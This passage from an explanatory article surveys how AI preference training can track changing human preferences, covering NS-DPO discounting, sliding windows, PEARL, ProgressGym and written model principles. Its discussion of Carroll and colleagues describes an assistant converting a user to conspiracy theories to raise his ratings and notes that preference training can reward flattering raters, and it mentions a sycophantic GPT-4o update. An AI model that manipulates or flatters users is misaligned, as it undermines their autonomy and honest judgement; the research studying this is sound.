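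They call these results early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may write about other topics because the new one handles some requests differently. Less variety in what people type also doesn't show that their beliefs have changed, or that they would now choose differently between two answers.

### Why outside tests cannot identify the cause

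Anyone can measure how an assistant has changed by asking it the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early example, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

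The nature of that change is disputed. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, added 500 numbers that aren't prime and found that GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" in March and mostly "not prime" in June, so it had swapped one guess for another without losing an ability. The 84.0% comes from a later version of the paper, in which half the numbers aren't prime and the March model got most of both kinds right. The choice of numbers probably explains the conflict. The newsletter left out numbers with small factors, while the paper drew from all non-primes, many of which are easy to recognise because they end in an even digit or a 5.

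Neither test shows why OpenAI's models changed. New labels, new weights, extra safety training or a changed setting could make replies shorter, and the companies rarely say what they altered. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly. It lists budgets, engineering limits and legal pressure as possible reasons for updates but does not investigate which caused them.

An assistant's behaviour can change for reasons other than its training feedback, as a case from 2026 shows. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a new default for how much the model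 reasons, an instruction to be less wordy, and a change containing a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The models themselves were not at fault (Willison, 2026), although a reward for quick edits might produce the same habit. Even with access to all its own records, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

A developer can separate the effect of new labels from the effect of new weights by training four versions of the same model and changing only the labels and weights. The figures below are invented and show the share of replies that agree with a user who is wrong.

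| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 20% | 45% |
| New labels | 22% | 48% |

Here the new weights add about 25 points and the new labels only 2 or 3, so the developer should look at the weights first.

Detecting a loop requires an experiment on people. A developer could assign users at random to one of two assistants for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same pairs of answers. If the groups choose differently, the assistants have changed the users' preferences. The developer could then train a model on each group's labels to see whether the difference carries over into the next version. Companies that run chatbots are best placed to do this, but Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could try it with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

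## How can training follow changing preferences, and which should it follow?

A developer who pools three years of labels trains the assistant on an average of what people wanted over those years. If preferences have changed, that average may not match what anyone wants now. Giving recent labels more weight brings the assistant closer to current preferences, though it isn't obvious that an assistant should always follow them.

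### Discounting old labels

Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It assumes that an answer's score depends on the time step $t$, such as the week, in which the rater judged it:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big)$$

Training aims for the scores at the present step, $T$. It uses the ordinary DPO loss but multiplies each label's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

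$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the chosen answer's implicit lead over the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. As $\gamma$ nears 1, the method approaches plain DPO.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses 5% of its weight at each step. After 50 steps, its weight is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of a new label's. The weights of all the steps add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however far back the data go.

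Suppose 73% of raters preferred the warm answer to the panicking user for 80 weeks, but only 27% have preferred it in the 20 weeks since. Overall, 64% of the labels favour the warm answer, so plain DPO gives it a lead of 0.57 points. NS-DPO puts 64% of its weight on the last 20 weeks, which lowers the warm answer's weighted share to 43% and puts it 0.27 points behind. This order matches raters' recent preference, but the gap is much smaller than the 1 point that the recent labels alone would give.

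### Less stale data, more noise

A smaller $\gamma$ removes more outdated labels but leaves fewer to average out random mistakes. Suppose the share of raters who prefer the warm answer has fallen by 0.2 percentage points a week for 100 weeks and is now 50%, and the developer has 20 labels from each week. The table shows the typical gap between the estimated share and the current one.

| $\gamma$ | Error from stale labels | Typical random error | Combined error |
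|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 9.9 points | 1.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.95 | 3.7 points | 1.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |

The best of these settings is 0.9. Faster drift or more labels per week would favour a smaller value. At 0.95 the weights add up to 20 weeks, but the random error is the same as with 39 equally weighted weeks, because the older labels still help average out mistakes.

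Son and colleagues derive a value for $\gamma$ from a limit on the total drift. Let $\theta^*_t$ be the parameters of the best possible assistant at step $t$. They assume that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \big\rVert \le B_T, \qquad\text{and set}\qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. The limit $B_T$ covers the whole path, so one sudden jump can use up as much of it as many small steps, and a change that later reverses counts twice. In their artificial test, eight parameters drift by a total of about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$.

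They prove that the trained assistant's reward falls short of the best possible assistant's by an amount at most proportional to $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the total drift $B_T$ is fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, while standard results without drift require four times as many. If preferences keep changing at a constant pace, $B_T$ grows as fast as the dataset and the bound never shrinks. The proof covers only a simple class of models and assumes that the developer knows $B_T$.

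### Tests with simulated drift

For their main experiments, Son and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They measured reward accuracy on labels from the final time step.

One test of NS-DPO simulated a gradual change with survey answers from different countries. The first 33 time steps followed opinion in the United States, the last 33 followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps in between mixed the two. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that plain DPO could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

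To simulate a sudden change, researchers labelled early pairs with one reward model and later pairs with another. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO and plain DPO performed about the same when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. In a third dataset, the labels changed from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When that change was gradual, NS-DPO's advantage was more than 10 points.

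In a control without drift, NS-DPO matched plain DPO, so discounting did no harm there, evidently because there was enough data to spare some. With only a few labels per topic, the extra noise from discounting would matter more.

These results show that the method works when drift follows a known pattern. In the tests that switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the time of the switch, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. For a switch at step 80, their rule gives 0.77, which leaves labels from that step with about half a percent of their original weight. The language-model tests also measured only whether the model ranked pairs correctly, so they don't show that people would have preferred its answers.

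### Sliding windows and selective forgetting

A sliding window keeps only the labels from the last $w$ steps. A window of 39 steps has the same average label age (19 steps) and the same random error as discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$. Twenty steps after a sudden change in preferences, labels collected since the change make up 51% of the window but have about 64% of the weight under discounting. After 39 steps, the window contains no outdated labels, while discounting still gives them about 14% of the weight.

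Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with training on a window of recent labels, but only in their artificial test. Both methods ended with similar accuracy, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps than even the best window. Its parameter $\gamma$ was also easier to set than the window length, with accuracy above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97. A window of 10 steps slowed training, and long windows included outdated labels.

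Both methods treat every topic alike. Users may tire of warm answers and still want correct ones, but discounting reduces the weight of old labels about facts as much as old labels about tone. A rare but important request, such as one for help with a dangerous chemical, may have no recent labels.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to forget only the preferences that have changed. It uses a small network of about 100,000 parameters to predict how much a user will like each candidate answer, without retraining the language model. The network also tracks its confidence about different features of users and answers. When a prediction is further off than usual for a user, the system lowers its confidence in only the features involved and tries more alternatives.

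They tested it on the PRISM ratings, with simulated changes in taste. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points out of 100 higher than a system that always picks the answer with the highest predicted score. It beat sliding-window and discounting methods by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the highest predicted score.

This supports selective forgetting but doesn't directly show that it works better than NS-DPO, because the comparison was with methods for choosing among ready-made answers. A careless rating can also produce a surprising error, just as a real change in preference can. The system lowers its confidence after about 40% of interactions, so ordinary noise probably triggers this quite often.

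### New labels on new answers

Reweighting can't add information about answers that no rater has seen. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it collected preference labels in weekly batches and used its latest chat models to write the answers, so the reward model kept learning from the kind of text it would have to score. Fresh labels like these reflect changes in both the answers and the raters, but the developer has to keep paying for them.

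Updating a model repeatedly can also make it lose skills. At first, Meta trained each new version only on the best answers from the version before it, and one version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained on the best answers from all earlier versions, which seemed to help.

More recent work suggests that this forgetting is usually partial. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to Anthropic's data in two stages, once with helpfulness before harmlessness and once in the opposite order. After the second stage, accuracy on the first objective was 61.4% in one order and 55.4% in the other, both above chance. With Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, training on coherence after verbosity reduced the model's average preference margin on verbosity by only 6.7%.

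Small losses can still matter if they affect safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) point out that even minor later training can weaken safe behaviour. They propose preparing for this by maximising the lowest reward among models within a certain KL divergence of the current one. An older method, *COPR* (2023), instead penalises each update for moving too far from the best models for earlier tasks. Both approaches protect earlier lessons, including any that people no longer agree with.

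An assistant may not need retraining to follow changes in individual tastes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences and revises it after feedback, for example when someone's favourite drink changes. The assistant can then adapt to that user without changing how it treats everyone else. A memory is less suitable for questions that a user's wishes shouldn't settle, such as which medical advice is safe.

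### Which changes should count?

All of these methods need somebody to decide whether the newer judgement is better. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, for example, an AI system should follow participants' later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them by then, but their earlier choices if they had grown tired.

Keswani and colleagues say that giving recent choices more weight works well when a person's preferences have legitimately changed, and that correcting for random errors works well when their answers are inconsistent. They also recommend asking people for their reasons, to find out why their choices changed. In their data, about 38% of participants were in the least stable group, and models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

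The assistant may itself have changed the person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. The person's view of what the assistant should have done may therefore depend on which state they are in.

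In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, which is more than leaving him alone. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead and maximises the ratings he gives at the time will therefore convert him.

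Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets.

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Locks in early views, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out help in improving on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
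| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Limits what the system can do, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that follows a person's original wishes can serve that person badly. If a user believes in conspiracy theories at the start, the system will keep him believing them and will pull him back if he starts to doubt. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

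Planning over a shorter period removes the reward for slow manipulation, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a good immediate reaction but later erodes the user's trust, and only a system that plans further ahead can take that into account.

Standard preference training resembles the third row of the table, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward an assistant for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO closest to the first and seventh rows, because the developer chooses today's preferences as the right ones, and future users then get an assistant built on preferences from their past.

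### Preferences after reflection

An assistant could follow the preferences people would hold after learning the facts and thinking them over, instead of their early or late preferences. This is a version of the table's seventh row. The panicking user may want to hear tonight that rehearsing is pointless but wish tomorrow that they had practised. If they rated the answers after the presentation, they would favour the candid one.

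Gebreegziabher and colleagues recommend collecting such delayed ratings because immediate ones may reward fluency more than usefulness. But later judgements aren't necessarily better. If the assistant spends the next day assuring the user that the presentation went well, that will affect the later rating too. The experiment with secretly swapped answers also showed that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made.

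Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight targets either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple. They assume that the developer already knows every reward function and how it changes, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lesson but comes to love playing. His ratings could match those of someone who was manipulated, yet most people would welcome this influence. Somebody therefore has to judge the influence itself, not just the ratings.

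They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their strictest target, in the last row of the table, allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. Failing this test could serve as a warning sign, since at least one version of the user would have reason to object, though the assistant isn't necessarily harmful.

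### Following moral change over centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider change over a much longer period. An assistant trained in an age that accepted slavery would have learned to accept it too, and might have helped to preserve it. They want AI systems to learn how moral views develop, so that training doesn't make today's moral mistakes last.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two versions of Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These 18 models represent the people of their time. An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces one of three tasks: keeping up with current values, anticipating later ones, or interacting with a model whose values it also influences. They score the system by comparing how models answer thousands of moral questions across 19 dimensions.

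The simplest strategy is to retrain the system on each century's preferences. The alternatives extend the trend of earlier centuries into the future, using a first-order or second-order projection. The figures below are for systems trained with DPO, each built on the previous century's model.

| Strategy | Keeping up | Anticipating | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
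| First-order projection | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order projection | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

With DPO, retraining did best at following changing preferences and even at predicting them, while the second-order projection did best when the model and people influenced each other. With reinforcement learning instead, the second-order projection did best at both following and predicting. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

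They also found that their models only partly reflected historical values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval books, and nearly all the historical documents are in English. A deeper problem is that the last two tasks score a system by how close it comes to the values of later centuries. This treats later values as better because they are later, an assumption that a developer would need to justify before following the newest preferences.

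### Written principles as an anchor

Developers can also decide some questions in writing instead of leaving them to ratings. OpenAI's published Model Spec and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude both include a principle against flattering people. Such a principle stays the same when users start giving flattery more thumbs-up ratings, and outsiders can compare the assistant's behaviour with it. Changes to the text can also be traced to a date and an author, unlike a gradual shift in ratings.

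In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this means choosing one set of preferences as the right one, so the objection to the seventh row of their table applies. The company makes the choice, and its principles may be wrong. The documents also change. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since publishing it in May 2024, and Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic warns in the newer text that parts of it will probably look mistaken in hindsight.

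Somebody must also interpret the principles. Anthropic's newer constitution relies mostly on judgement, with only a few absolute rules, so much depends on how Claude and its trainers understand the text. Raters already disagree about what "helpful" means. A new version of an AI judge could also apply the same sentence more strictly than the old one, which would change the labels even though the wording stayed the same.

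Writing down a principle does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. But the Spec did provide a standard for judging the update other than its popularity in trials.

The length, layout and tone of responses can follow recent labels or each user's stored preferences, because little harm follows if the trend reverses. Principles on honesty, safety and the limits on influencing users should change only when somebody deliberately rewrites them and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly separates rules that nobody can override from defaults, such as tone, that users can change.

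After such a decision, it would be better to judge the old pairs again than to give older labels less weight, since a label's age doesn't show whether it fits the new text. At less than a cent per label, an AI judge could relabel 100,000 pairs for under $1,000, and people could check a sample to see whether it had applied the revision correctly.
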